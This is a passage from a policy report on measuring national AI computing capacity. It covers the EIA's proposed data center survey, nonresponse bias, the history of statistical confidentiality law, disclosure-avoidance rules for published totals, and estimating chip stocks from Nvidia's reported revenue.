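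EIA's authority to ask about chips is less secure. An operator could argue that an energy statute covers megawatts but not processor models. EIA could reply that the number and type of chips determine how much power a site will need next year. It used similar reasoning to ask for machine counts in the mining survey, but the settlement left the argument untested. Questions about which AI developer rents the chips would be harder still to justify as energy data, so the government would do better to rely on the Defense Production Act or a new law for those.

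The Clean Cloud Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would authorize EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency to collect annual electricity data from data centers, cryptocurrency miners and the utilities that serve them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) calls on Congress to require standardized reports from each facility.

A company that ignores a mandatory EIA form can face a civil penalty. When the miners sued, the maximum was $12,937 per violation, adjusted each year for inflation. That is less than half the price of a $30,000 accelerator. EIA's forms have traditionally warned that the penalty can apply for each day of delay, so a month's delay could cost about $390,000, or the price of 13 accelerators. This is a small expense for a company with 100,000 of them. The penalty probably still encourages public companies to respond, because their lawyers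 do not like to leave a legal duty unmet and the press would report a fine.

### Europe's compulsory reports

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires owners and operators to report on data centers whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

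On the European form, operators report floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat and the share of renewable energy. They also report server and storage capacity, so the form comes closer to measuring computing than a pure energy survey would. But the server figure is based on a standard efficiency test for ordinary processors, which gives little idea of how many accelerators a site has. In a colocation center, the operator also has to get the figure from its tenants, who own the machines.

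Well under half of the eligible data centers appear to have filed in the first round. One reason is that the directive leaves enforcement and penalties to the member states, which had until October 2025, a year after the first reports were due, to write most of it into national law. Operators who failed to file in 2024 therefore often faced no national enforcement. The share that filed is an estimate, because no government had a complete list of the data centers above 500 kilowatts when reporting began.

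Some errors in returns like these are easy to find. A site's PUE, for example, cannot be below 1, so an operator who reports 0.9 has probably swapped two figures or measured them at different times. A server capacity that is wrong by a factor of three would not violate any such rule, and the agency would need a second figure, such as the number and model of chips, to notice the error.

### The voluntary pilots of 2026

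On March 25, 2026, EIA returned to surveying data centers, announcing pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 data center operators in those places. It sent web questionnaires to companies in the two states and planned to interview those around Washington, DC, in person. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics".

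On the same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the agency to support a compulsory annual survey. In the letter, published by her office, she asked for hourly, annual and peak consumption and for the prices that large users pay. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on April 9 that the pilots had to be voluntary because they used a standing OMB approval that only covers voluntary tests. The agency regarded the pilots as a step toward a national mandatory survey (EIA 2026). A second group would follow in at least three more states, and the agency expected to finish both groups by September 30.

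Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the pilots were voluntary, covered only a fraction of the country's data centers and required each company to report on only one site (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The one-site rule would ruin a census, because a company with one huge campus and nine small sites could describe a small one and count as a full respondent. All 196 companies could answer while most of the computing capacity went unreported. But EIA ran the pilots to learn which questions operators can answer well, and one site per company is enough for that.

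The most valuable results for a census would be how many companies replied and what reasons the others gave for not replying. EIA had asked for responses to the first pilots by May. As of late November, Voltgrid News, a trade publication on chips and power, could find no published results. EIA has proposed a national survey before outsiders can see how the pilots went.

### The proposal of November 27, 2026

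The proposed survey is Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. The details here come from Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), which summarizes EIA's notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

- The survey would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW.
- EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year.
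- Filling in the forms would take 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. At the notice's rate of $94.94 an hour, that is about $830 per form and $1.16 million for the whole industry.
- The survey would run in 2027 and collect data for the year before.
- The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

A facility is a separate building, or a clearly defined part of one, that houses servers, storage and network equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling must also report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal. A hypothetical campus of four buildings that share a substation but not a cooling plant would be a borderline case. It could file one form or four, but if each building held 30,000 chips, all 120,000 would be reported either way.

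A threshold based on design capacity is sensible because sites do not drop in and out of the survey when operators replace chips or leave racks empty. If a site's PUE is 1.3, 1 MW of IT design capacity is enough for about 930 H100s. That is close to the 1,000-chip threshold at which 127 sites covered 95 percent of an invented country's stock. Real coverage of computing in general could be lower, since about a quarter of American servers in 2023 were outside the big purpose-built and colocation centers, often in closets or rooms in other buildings. AI accelerators are probably more concentrated than that.

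The notice does not state whether answering would be mandatory. A mandatory survey is more likely, because Abbey's letter said that EIA planned one after the pilots and the law would allow it. The notice also does not list the questions. It refers to energy consumption and to "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could include a count of servers or chips or could be limited to floor area and cooling equipment.

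The survey could not measure AI capacity without a question about chips, even if every operator answered. Data centers also run email, banking and video, and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2024 that AI used only 10 to 20 percent of their electricity. The AI share has surely grown since then, but a form that recorded only total electricity use would not show by how much. Even at a site used only for AI, megawatts are a poor guide to computing capacity, as the 100 MW example showed.

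The form lacks a short question about how many accelerators of each model a site holds and how many of them work. If answering it took each of the 1,400 operators three more hours, the total extra cost would be about $400,000 a year, the price of 13 accelerators. Agencies have to ask the public during the comment period whether the data would be useful and whether the estimate of the work is accurate, so anyone who wants the form to ask about chips has until January 26 to propose it.

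After that date EIA must publish a second notice and allow at least 30 more days for comments. EIA published such a notice in May for its proposed annual survey of manufacturers (EIA, 2026). If OMB then used all of its 30 days, the earliest EIA could have approval is the end of March 2027. Approval lasts at most three years, and then EIA must repeat the whole procedure.

### Which missing answers matter

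Suppose the country has 10 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity and EIA sends its form to 1,400 sites. Fifty large sites hold 70 percent of the capacity, and the other 1,350 hold the remaining 30 percent. If the sites within each group are identical, each large site holds 140,000 H100-equivalents and each small one about 2,200, so one large site has as much capacity as about 63 small ones.

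At a response rate of 95 percent, 70 sites do not answer. If all 70 are small, the survey misses about 1.6 percent of the country's capacity. If ten of them are large, it misses about 15 percent. The response rate is the same in both cases, so an official who read only that figure would think the two surveys equally good.

The table also includes a survey that looks much worse, in which all 50 large sites answer but half of the small ones do not. The last column shows the result when the agency tries to correct for the gap in the simplest way, by scaling up the total in proportion to the number of missing forms.

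| Sites that did not answer | Response rate | Capacity on the returns | After simple scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 small | 95% | 98.4% | 103.6% |
| 60 small, 10 large | 95% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| 675 small | 52% | 85.0% | 164.1% |

The survey with a 52 percent response rate captures slightly more capacity than the one with a 95 percent response rate. Simple scaling makes two of the three totals less accurate because it treats each missing site as average.

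This affects how an agency should follow up with operators who have not replied. If an EIA employee needs a full 40-hour week to get a return from one large site, spending that week on small sites would recover as much capacity only if each took 38 minutes or less. The agency should therefore call the 50 large operators before the form goes out, find the person who has the figures and settle what "working" or "IT design capacity" means at each site. Automatic reminders are enough for most small sites. The Census Bureau similarly gives the largest American companies their own account managers.

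Some companies would run more than one of the 50 sites. If one company ran ten of them and declined to answer, the survey would miss 14 percent of the country's capacity. Legally requiring answers matters most for major cloud companies, because no other company's answers could stand in for theirs, just as none could stand in for TSMC's in the chip industry's count.

EIA's survey of utilities that disconnect households periodically covers all utilities above a certain size. In the years between, EIA collects data mainly from the larger ones and estimates the rest with a model. An AI census that took quarterly returns only from the largest sites could estimate the rest in the same way.

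### Filling the gaps

Some sites will not answer no matter what the agency does, and imputation replaces their missing figures with estimates. The simplest improvement on the last column of the table is to scale up large and small sites separately. In the second case, 40 of the 50 large sites and 1,290 of the 1,350 small sites answered. Multiplying the reported total for large sites by 50/40 and the reported total for small sites by 1,350/1,290 gives exactly the right estimate.

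Scaling by group is exact only because the sites in each group are identical. Suppose that the ten silent large sites are twice as big as the 40 that answered, which is plausible if the companies with the most to hide build the biggest sites. The returns would then miss 23 percent of the combined capacity of large and small sites because of those ten alone. Scaling by group would recover about half of the missing capacity and leave the national estimate almost 12 percent too low.

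Better estimates use facts about the particular site. If the site answered last year, the agency can start from that figure, but at the present pace of growth, reusing it unchanged would typically miss about 70 percent of the site's current capacity. A safer method is to increase the figure by the growth rate of similar sites that answered in both years.

If a site has never answered, the agency may still know its design capacity from a building permit or a utility. If that capacity is 100 MW, and other AI sites that opened in the same year hold 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the estimate is 100,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison sites must have chips of a similar age. The agency can use the same ratio when an operator reports its megawatts but leaves the chip question blank. It should mark every imputed figure in its files and publish the imputed share of the total, as Statistics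 Canada does for its survey of manufacturers.

A nonresponse bias analysis tries to find out whether those who did not answer differ from those who did. For a total estimated by simple scaling, the error per site has a standard formula:

error = nonresponse rate × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

In the second row of the table, the 1,330 sites that answered average 6,366 H100-equivalents, and the 70 that did not answer average 21,905. The error is 0.05 × (6,366 − 21,905), or −777 per site. Over 1,400 sites, that comes to −1.09 million H100-equivalents, the 10.9 percent shortfall in the table.

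The agency cannot apply the formula directly because it does not know the average for the sites that did not answer. It can compare the two groups on facts it has for all sites, such as design capacity, region and type of operator. It can also compare prompt respondents with those who answered only after the fourth reminder, assuming that reluctant respondents resemble refusers. That assumption is weak for data centers, where a late return may come from a disorganized university and a refusal from a company's legal department. The most reliable check is to choose a few of the silent sites at random and make every effort to get their figures, including imposing a penalty if the law allows one.

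OMB's standards for federal surveys call for a bias analysis when fewer than 80 percent of units respond. An AI census with a 95 percent response rate would pass that test even if the nonrespondents held 15 percent of the country's capacity. The agency should also apply the threshold to capacity, weighting responses by the design capacity listed in the frame. None of these methods detects a site that is missing from the frame.

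### What operators object to

Operators make two main complaints, that the forms are too much work and that the answers are dangerous to give.

Answering the proposed EIA survey looks like modest work. EIA puts the cost at $830 per form, about a tenth of one percent of the roughly $700,000 that a site drawing 1 MW all year pays for electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. However, the mining companies in the Texas case alleged that EIA had underestimated the burden, and the estimate of 8.7 hours may be too low for some sites. A colocation operator with 40 tenants would spend 20 hours on the chip count question alone if each tenant needed half an hour of emails before revealing its count.

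Having each large tenant report its own chips would avoid most of this work. EIA reduced the work in its pilots by giving each site only some of the questions. A census could similarly spare small sites the detailed questions about leases and network links. Duplication is also a fair complaint, because a 60 MW site may soon appear in EIA's survey, in its utility's reports to EIA and in a federal list of large loads. The operator should not have to supply the same address three times in three formats.

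Supporters of reporting reply that a lack of data also costs money. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that without data for each facility, grid operators have to make cautious assumptions, which lead them to buy more capacity than they need and raise costs for everyone. This is a good argument for asking about megawatts, but it does little to justify asking about chip models, which interest utilities less. Questions about chips have to be justified by the other purposes of a census.

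The second complaint covers several fears. A list of sites with their chips, suppliers and backup power could help a thief or saboteur. At $30,000 each, 10,000 accelerators are worth $300 million. Competitors could learn how much capacity a company has, and TSMC regarded that information as a trade secret when it left the chip industry's own survey. The miners in Texas objected to disclosing such information to the government at all.

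The physical danger is easy to exaggerate. EIA publishes the location and capacity of individual power plants, and people who live near a 100 MW data center know it is there. Outsiders do not know what is inside, and EIA proposes to publish that information only as aggregates under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. An agency can also reduce the damage from a leak by collecting only what it needs. A national total requires the number of chips at a site, but not a building plan or the position of the backup generators.

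Operators have better grounds to worry about how officials might use the figures. The Clean Cloud Act would use the data it collects to set fees, and would make some of the data public. An operator charged in proportion to its reported electricity use has a reason to underreport it, or to argue that its site is below the threshold. EIA can check reported electricity use against a utility's meter, but it has no similar way to check answers about chips. Asking about chips on a form that also determined a fee would therefore invite errors that would be hard to find.

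## Protecting confidential returns

Operators fear that officials will use their survey answers against them. American companies, statisticians and prosecutors have fought over such use for more than a century, and the resulting laws determine what the government could promise operators in a census of computing capacity today.

### From the census law of 1909 to the St. Regis case

Early in the 20th century the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency that investigated large companies, asked to see the forms that factories had filed with the Census Bureau. The cabinet secretary in charge of both agencies ordered the census director to open the files, but the director refused because the Census Bureau had promised secrecy. The dispute went up to the cabinet, which sided with the director (Anderson and Seltzer 2009, *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*). Congress then wrote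 the promise into a 1909 law, which let the Census Bureau use factory returns only for statistics and let only its sworn employees read them.

Congress suspended this promise during the Second World War. In March 1942 it let the Commerce Department give any agency any record the agency wanted for the conduct of the war, including forms that companies had already filed. The census director had proposed the change, after the administration forced out a predecessor who opposed it. Agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days. Businesses seem to have accepted this, and the old protection returned in 1947. A government that regarded AI chips as a matter of national defense might well suspend it again.

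Regulators kept asking for census returns after the war. In the late 1950s, investigators from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, asked Ed Goldfield of the Census Bureau for the returns of certain companies. Goldfield told them to copy the blank form, put the FTC's name on it and send it out, since they had the legal power to demand the same facts. They replied that this would not work, because companies had answered the census honestly in the belief that no harm would follow. Goldfield told this story in a 1991 interview, so the wording is probably not exact, but it is consistent with what the FTC did next. The Census Bureau had encouraged companies to keep a copy of each form, and the FTC began to subpoena the copies.

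One of the companies was St. Regis, a paper manufacturer that the FTC was investigating for buying up other firms. The form it had filled in carried a promise that the government could not use it "for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation." In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices nevertheless ruled for the FTC. The majority held that the census law restricted only the officials who received the forms, not copies in a company's own files. The FTC could in any case have made St. Regis supply the same facts from its other records. Even the solicitor general, who argued the case for the government, had told the Court he thought the copies were protected. Justice Black pointed out in dissent that the Census Bureau does not regulate anybody, so a promise against regulation meant little unless it bound the rest of the government.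 St. Regis also owed $100 for each day it had refused to comply, or about $57,000.

While the case was pending, Census Director Richard Scammon complained to the Justice Department that the Bureau lacked reports from some of the largest companies it surveyed for a few basic statistical series. He wanted to win the argument and gave no figures, but if he was right, the Bureau was losing the reports that are hardest to replace.

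Congress reversed the ruling within a year. The House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962) contains two days of hearings on bills to protect companies' copies of their census forms. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, instead wanted to open the original forms to antitrust enforcers too, but he lost. Since October 1962, no court or agency has been able to make a company hand over its copy. The amendment doesn't protect the facts on the form, so the FTC can still ask a company the same questions in its own name, as Goldfield suggested.

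### The Justice Department and EIA's data

The 1962 amendment covered only the Census Bureau. Returns to EIA, which Congress created in 1977, had no equivalent protection, and energy companies soon objected. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), eight of them challenged a compulsory financial form and claimed that antitrust agencies had helped shape it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981). Justice Powell dissented, noting that EIA compelled 27 companies to answer 7,200 separate requests. The Energy Department passed the answers to antitrust enforcers when they asked.

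After oil prices rose in late 1989 and again during the Persian Gulf crisis, the Justice Department suspected oil companies of fixing prices and asked EIA for individual companies' data. EIA refused, and the department closed its investigation without the data. It then reopened the matter, and on March 20, 1991, its Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that settled the question against EIA. EIA later told electricity companies that the Federal Energy Administration Act required it to give company data to any federal agency that requested them for official use, which could include law enforcement.

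EIA's independence did not protect its confidential returns. The administrator does not need approval from anyone else in the Energy Department to collect or analyze data, according to Lawson, Holt and Ratner, in *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* rates EIA's professional autonomy as the strongest of any federal statistical agency. But the 1991 opinion concerned a duty in EIA's own founding laws, which even an independent administrator must obey. The most EIA could do in its internal standards of September 2002 was require that requests come from an official of at least the administrator's rank and state its intention to share data only for statistical purposes.

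### The statistical confidentiality act

Three months later Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which it reenacted in 2018. CIPSEA applies when an agency collects information under a pledge to use it only for statistics. The agency may not then disclose the information in identifiable form for any other purpose, including regulation, law enforcement and court proceedings, unless the company gives informed consent. An employee who willfully breaks this rule commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Congress also addressed the 1991 opinion directly, so the older energy laws no longer give other agencies access to data that EIA collects under such a pledge.

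The protection covers only the data that EIA collects under the pledge. If an agency may use answers for other purposes, it has to warn companies before they respond. The proposed data center survey would come under CIPSEA. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office described the data as necessary to hold data center companies accountable, including for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. Under CIPSEA, EIA could publish figures that show whether data centers as a group use more power than expected, but it could not tell a senator whether a particular company had kept its promise.

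CIPSEA has two weaknesses. Its main rule covers information that an agency has acquired, and in 1961 the Supreme Court read similar language as not covering a company's own copy. A law establishing a compute census should therefore repeat the 1962 amendment, which protected those copies. Congress can also weaken confidentiality protections, as it did for personal data at the National Center for Education Statistics after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Anderson and Seltzer doubt that officials could withstand another sustained attack on confidentiality if the public purpose seemed important enough. They also observe that Congress has defended confidentiality better than courts or presidents have, at least after a dispute became public.

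The Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department invoked for its AI reporting rule, restricts publication and disclosure of the information collected, with a maximum penalty of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, but it does not stop the government from acting on that information. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the Federal Register that it planned to use the answers to judge whether action was needed to make AI models safer or more available to the defense industry. BIS also enforces the export controls on chips, so the same bureau would read companies' returns and investigate diverted shipments.

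It is less clear whether BIS could share the answers with other agencies. In 1981 the Justice Department considered a similar clause in the export control law of the time. It concluded that most of the confidential information could go to other federal agencies without a special finding, which was necessary only for release to the public. The Defense Production Act's clause could be open to the same reading, and a cautious company would assume it is.

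### When a total gives a company away

Published totals can reveal what companies reported, even if the forms themselves stay secret. Suppose three companies have chips in a region. The largest has 500,000 H100-equivalents, the second 300,000 and the third 40,000, and the agency publishes the total of 840,000. The second company can subtract its own 300,000 and learn that the largest has at most 540,000, which is 8 percent above the true figure.

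Statisticians guard against this with the p-percent rule. If T is the total, x₁ the largest company's value and x₂ the second largest, the total is unsafe to publish when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the number of chips everyone else holds, which is also the error in the second company's estimate of the largest company's count. In North, the left side is 40,000 and, with p set at 10, the right side is 50,000, so the agency withholds the total. If the small company had 60,000 chips instead, the estimate would be 12 percent too high and the agency could publish the total. The rule tests only the second company's estimate of the largest because no other single company can make a closer estimate in percentage terms.

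Under its 2002 standards, EIA first withholds any figure that comes from only one or two companies. It tests the rest with the pq rule, a stricter version of the p-percent rule. The pq rule assumes that companies can guess any rival's figure to within q percent. If q is 50, the second company can guess the small company's 40,000 to within 20,000, so only 20,000 counts as protection. EIA does not reveal its values of p and q. A competitor who knew that p was 10 would learn from a withheld total that everyone outside the top two had less than a tenth of the leader's capacity.

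Withholding one number is rarely enough. Suppose the country has two other regions, South with 600,000 and West with 900,000, and the agency publishes those figures and the national total of 2,340,000. Anyone can subtract the two figures from the total to get the 840,000 for North. The agency therefore has to withhold a second region's figure, so that readers learn only the sum of the two.

The agency must choose carefully which other region to withhold. Withholding South would lose less detail because it is smaller, but it may not protect the leader in North. Suppose the leader also owns 550,000 of the chips in South, while the second company has 30,000 and others have 20,000. The second company can subtract its own 330,000 chips across both regions from their total of 1,440,000 and estimate that its rival has 1,110,000. The true figure is 1,050,000, so the estimate is within 6 percent,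 which is closer than the company could get using North alone. The agency should withhold West instead if other companies own the chips there. When a table also divides each region by type of operator, readers can subtract down the columns as well as along the rows, so protecting one figure usually means withholding at least four.

Adding noise avoids the gaps. The agency multiplies each company's figure by a random factor 10 to 15 percent above or below 1, and adds up the results. If the factors in North are 1.12 for the largest company, 0.9 for the second and 1.1 for the third, the published total is 874,000. If the second company subtracts its own figure from that total to estimate the largest company's, it now gets 574,000, which is 15 percent too high. Even if it knew the method and assumed that the third company had nothing, it could only narrow its rival's figure to between about 460,000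 and 730,000. The published total is 4 percent too high, an error equal to about 12 days of growth at the current pace.

Each company should keep the same noise factor at all its sites and in every quarter, because competitors could average out errors that changed. In a concentrated market, however, the errors do not cancel. If one company had 35 percent of the country's capacity and a factor of 1.12, that factor alone would raise the national total by more than 4 percent. An agency could avoid this by leaving the national total exact, if that total passes the p-percent rule, and adding noise only to the regional figures.

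Publishing coarser regions is the simplest method. If the 900,000 chips in West belong to three other companies, with 350,000, 300,000 and 250,000, then North and West together easily pass the rule, and the agency would publish their total of 1,740,000. Readers could already work out that sum from the table with two withheld figures, so printing it reveals nothing new. Grid planners would lose the most, but they can get the megawatts at each location from utilities.

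### A market with a few dominant owners

The table shows an invented country with 10 million H100-equivalents. Four companies own 90 percent of them, and many small companies own the rest. The table's figures are in thousands.

| Region | A | B | C | D | Small companies | Total | Held outside the top two | 10% of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1,800 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2,700 | 100 | 180 |
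| South | 900 | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 300 | 3,300 | 1,400 | 100 |
| West | 800 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 400 | 2,700 | 1,200 | 80 |
| North | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,300 | 200 | 100 |
| Country | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 350 |

Only East fails. Merging it with North gives a total of 4 million, of which 1.2 million belongs to companies other than A and C, so the combined figure is safe. The agency could then publish a national total and separate totals for South, West, and the combined East and North region. A census of a concentrated industry can still be published, because four large companies conceal each other's figures fairly well wherever at least three of them are present.

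Confidentiality is much harder to protect when one owner dominates the market. If A had 7 million chips, B 2.7 million and everyone else 300,000 combined, even the national total would fail the rule, because B could subtract its own chips and know A's to within 5 percent. The agency would then need A's permission to publish anything. CIPSEA allows disclosure with consent, and a listed company that already describes its data centers to investors might agree. Similarly, EIA can continue to publish figures that it has always published without protecting individual companies, if it announces this in the Federal Register and nobody raises a substantive objection.

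A table by chip design would risk exposing individual operators' figures even in a less concentrated market. Google operates most TPUs, so a total for TPUs would be close to Google's own figure. Combining TPUs with Amazon's Trainium chips would not help much, since Amazon could subtract its own count and estimate Google's. Grouping chips by release year would be safer, because every large operator has chips from several years.

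Rapid growth can also expose a confidential return. Suppose the total for South rises from 3.3 million in one quarter to 3.7 million in the next, and local newspapers report that only one large site opened there. Both totals pass the rule, but the difference between them nearly equals the size of the new site. The agency should apply the rule to quarterly changes as well as totals, and publish half-yearly figures for a region when a quarterly change fails.

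### Honest answers and useful inspections

The legal history leaves a government with a dilemma. If it promises to use the returns only for statistics, companies have little reason to lie, but its inspectors can't compare the returns with the chips they find at a site. If it lets inspectors see the returns, companies have something to lose by answering truthfully. The evidence that the promise makes answers more honest is mostly testimony. The most persuasive comes from the FTC's investigators, who wanted census forms because they trusted them more than answers to their own questions, though they had good reason to prefer their own. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

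The cleanest solution is two separate collections. EIA or the Census Bureau would run a statistical census under CIPSEA, and BIS or another regulator would demand its own reports under its own powers. Companies would know which confidentiality promise applied to each form. Filing twice would add little work. Under the tiered schedule described earlier, in which 27 large sites file quarterly and 100 smaller ones annually, a second set of returns would cost operators a total of only about $120,000 a year.

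A more awkward problem arises when the two sets of returns disagree. If ten companies tell the statistical agency that they have 2 million chips and tell the regulator that they have 1.8 million, the law will prevent the statisticians from saying which company gave two answers. But the regulator can give its data to the statisticians, who could then compare the returns and publish the overall gap of 10 percent, if it passes the same disclosure test as any other figure. The regulator would learn that somebody was underreporting and could inspect all ten. This would work less well if only the 15 companies BIS expected in 2024 had to file, and one of them had most of the chips.

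A government could instead have companies file a single return with a statistical agency, which would keep it sealed. An inspector could open a company's return only under conditions set out in law, such as a judge's order after an inspection had found too many chips. Supporters can argue that returns would rarely be opened, so most companies would answer as they do now, and that the government would have the figures at hand in an emergency.

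Researchers can already apply through one website for access to confidential data from any federal statistical agency, as EIA described in December 2025. Once an application succeeds, EIA collects further information to meet its own security requirements. It sought White House approval for this collection under its *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments*. Researchers may use the data only to produce statistics, so giving inspectors access would require a new law. It would also require a new confidentiality promise to companies, whose lawyers would have to treat every return as possible evidence, even if no judge had ever opened one. Lawyers could also point out that the conditions might change after a company had answered, because the wartime law of 1942 applied to forms already on file.

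The remaining option is a regulatory register that feeds statistics. Operators would report their sites and chips to a regulator, and a statistical agency would calculate totals from the entries. This needs only one filing and would keep up with growth better than an annual survey. Its main advantage is that inspectors could check any entry against the building, so a company that lied would risk being caught. However, anything companies did to avoid regulation would also distort the statistics. If a regulatory duty started at 101,000 chips, an operator with 105,000 might claim that 5,000 of them were in storage to stay below the threshold. Its return would then understate its capacity by about 5 percent, and the national total would be too low as well.

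An inspector can count chips, so a regulatory register is a reasonable place to record their number, model, location and operator. Outsiders would find it much harder to check what share of the chips is working, how busy they are, and what a company plans to buy, so a promise to use the answers only for statistics matters more for these questions. A government could therefore put the first group of questions in a register and the second in a CIPSEA survey, with the same site codes in both. This would still mean two collections, but they would overlap very little.

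### One list of critical sites

Any of these designs produces a file that foreign governments and thieves would like to have. In the invented country where 50 of 1,400 sites held 70 percent of the capacity, somebody with a stolen copy could find those 50 sites by sorting the file by size. If the file also listed substations, a saboteur could identify the few whose loss would stop the most computing. If it named tenants, a rival government could estimate how much capacity each AI developer had.

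CIPSEA's penalties for employees who leak offer little protection against hackers in other countries. Hackers have breached government systems before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken the records of more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. In 2023 hackers based in China broke into the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department controls chip exports.

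The agency can reduce the damage from a theft by splitting the file. One system would hold names and addresses and another would hold chips and tenants, with a random code for each site to connect them. Statisticians calculating regional totals need the region but not the street address. Inspectors need the address, but they could carry only the records for the sites they are visiting that week. A thief would have to break into both systems and get the list of codes to match the two sets of records.

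Deleting old returns also helps protect confidentiality. Anderson and Seltzer note that Australian statisticians in the 19th century were willing to destroy individual forms to protect the people who had filled them in. A statistical census could delete its returns after about two years, which is long enough to use earlier returns to estimate answers missing from later ones. A regulatory register would have to keep its records longer, because investigators tracing a diverted chip need to know its previous owners.

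The largest sites need stricter protection than the rest. If the agency kept full records for the top 50 on a computer with no network connection, someone who broke into the main system would get details of only the 1,350 smaller sites, which hold 30 percent of the country's capacity. Staff would have to update those 50 records by hand four times a year, which is manageable.

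## Estimates from chip sales, building sites and electricity records

Outsiders can already estimate part of what a census would record. Without asking operators to fill in a form, analysts can use chip companies' published revenue, building permits, satellite images of cooling equipment, and utilities' electricity records. A government could use these estimates to check its census returns if it knew how wrong each method can be.

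### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many GPUs it sells, but it does report its revenue from computing products every quarter. Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips in four steps:

1. Analysts subtract the small part that comes from software and cloud services, about 1 to 5 percent.
2. They divide the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix.
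3. They divide each model's revenue by an average price, which they estimate from press reports and analysts' notes.
4. They spread the chips over calendar quarters, because Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later, and convert them to H100-equivalents.

Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Subtracting 3 percent leaves $10.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of the B200, the first main Blackwell model, at $33,000 to $42,000. At about $37,000, the middle of that range, the revenue corresponds to about 287,000 chips. Two of the three months fell in 2024, which gives about 191,000 chips for the last quarter of that year. The table in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists 201,000. Each chip does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so together they add about half a million H100-equivalents to the stock.

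The price is the weakest number in this calculation. At $33,000 the same revenue would have bought 323,000 chips, and at $42,000 only 254,000.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that through October the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. This allowed a rare check on Epoch AI's model, which gave 4.3 million Hoppers (8 percent too high) and 2.54 million Blackwells (15 percent too low). In H100-equivalents the two errors partly cancel, leaving the model's total about 7 percent too low.

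Huang actually spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", the GB200, which contains two B200s. If a census form asked for "number of GPUs" without defining the term, companies trying to be accurate could give answers that were wrong by a factor of two.

Estimates for other designers are less certain. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It estimates the price by adding up component costs and assuming that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of 50 to 65 percent. If a TPU costs $2,000 to make, the price is $4,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $5,700 at 65 percent, so $10 billion in revenue would mean either 2.5 million or 1.75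 million chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts and describes its own ranges as "relatively unprincipled."

The revisions in Epoch AI's *Changelog* give a good idea of how uncertain these estimates are. In January 2026 Epoch AI noted in its database that it was relatively confident Amazon had received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Two months later, after considering Amazon's disclosures, it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It also revised its TPU figures in January, after deciding that Google had switched to newer models sooner than Epoch AI had thought. That raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent but their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent, so a nearly correct chip count can still produce a badly wrong capacity estimate.

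Most of the 90 percent intervals in the database span a factor of about two, from a third below the central figure to half above it. They are narrower for Nvidia's older chips. For the third quarter of 2024, the interval runs from 676,000 to 930,000 for the H100 and its successor, the H200, and from 16,000 to 72,000 for Google's TPU v6e, which had just come out.

### Sold, running and retired

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the sales database opened to the public. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Its *AI chips* gives a growth rate of 2.6 times a year as of November 2026. At that rate, cumulative sales of 16 million at the end of September 2025 would have reached about 42 million a year later. If the total is as uncertain as most of its parts, the true figure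 could be from 28 million to 63 million.

Capacity that grows 2.6-fold a year doubles about every nine months, slower than the seven-month average since 2022. Epoch AI finds a similar slowdown in quarterly additions to capacity, which grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a perfect count published six months late would cover 62 percent of the capacity on publication day, compared with 55 percent at the average pace since 2022.

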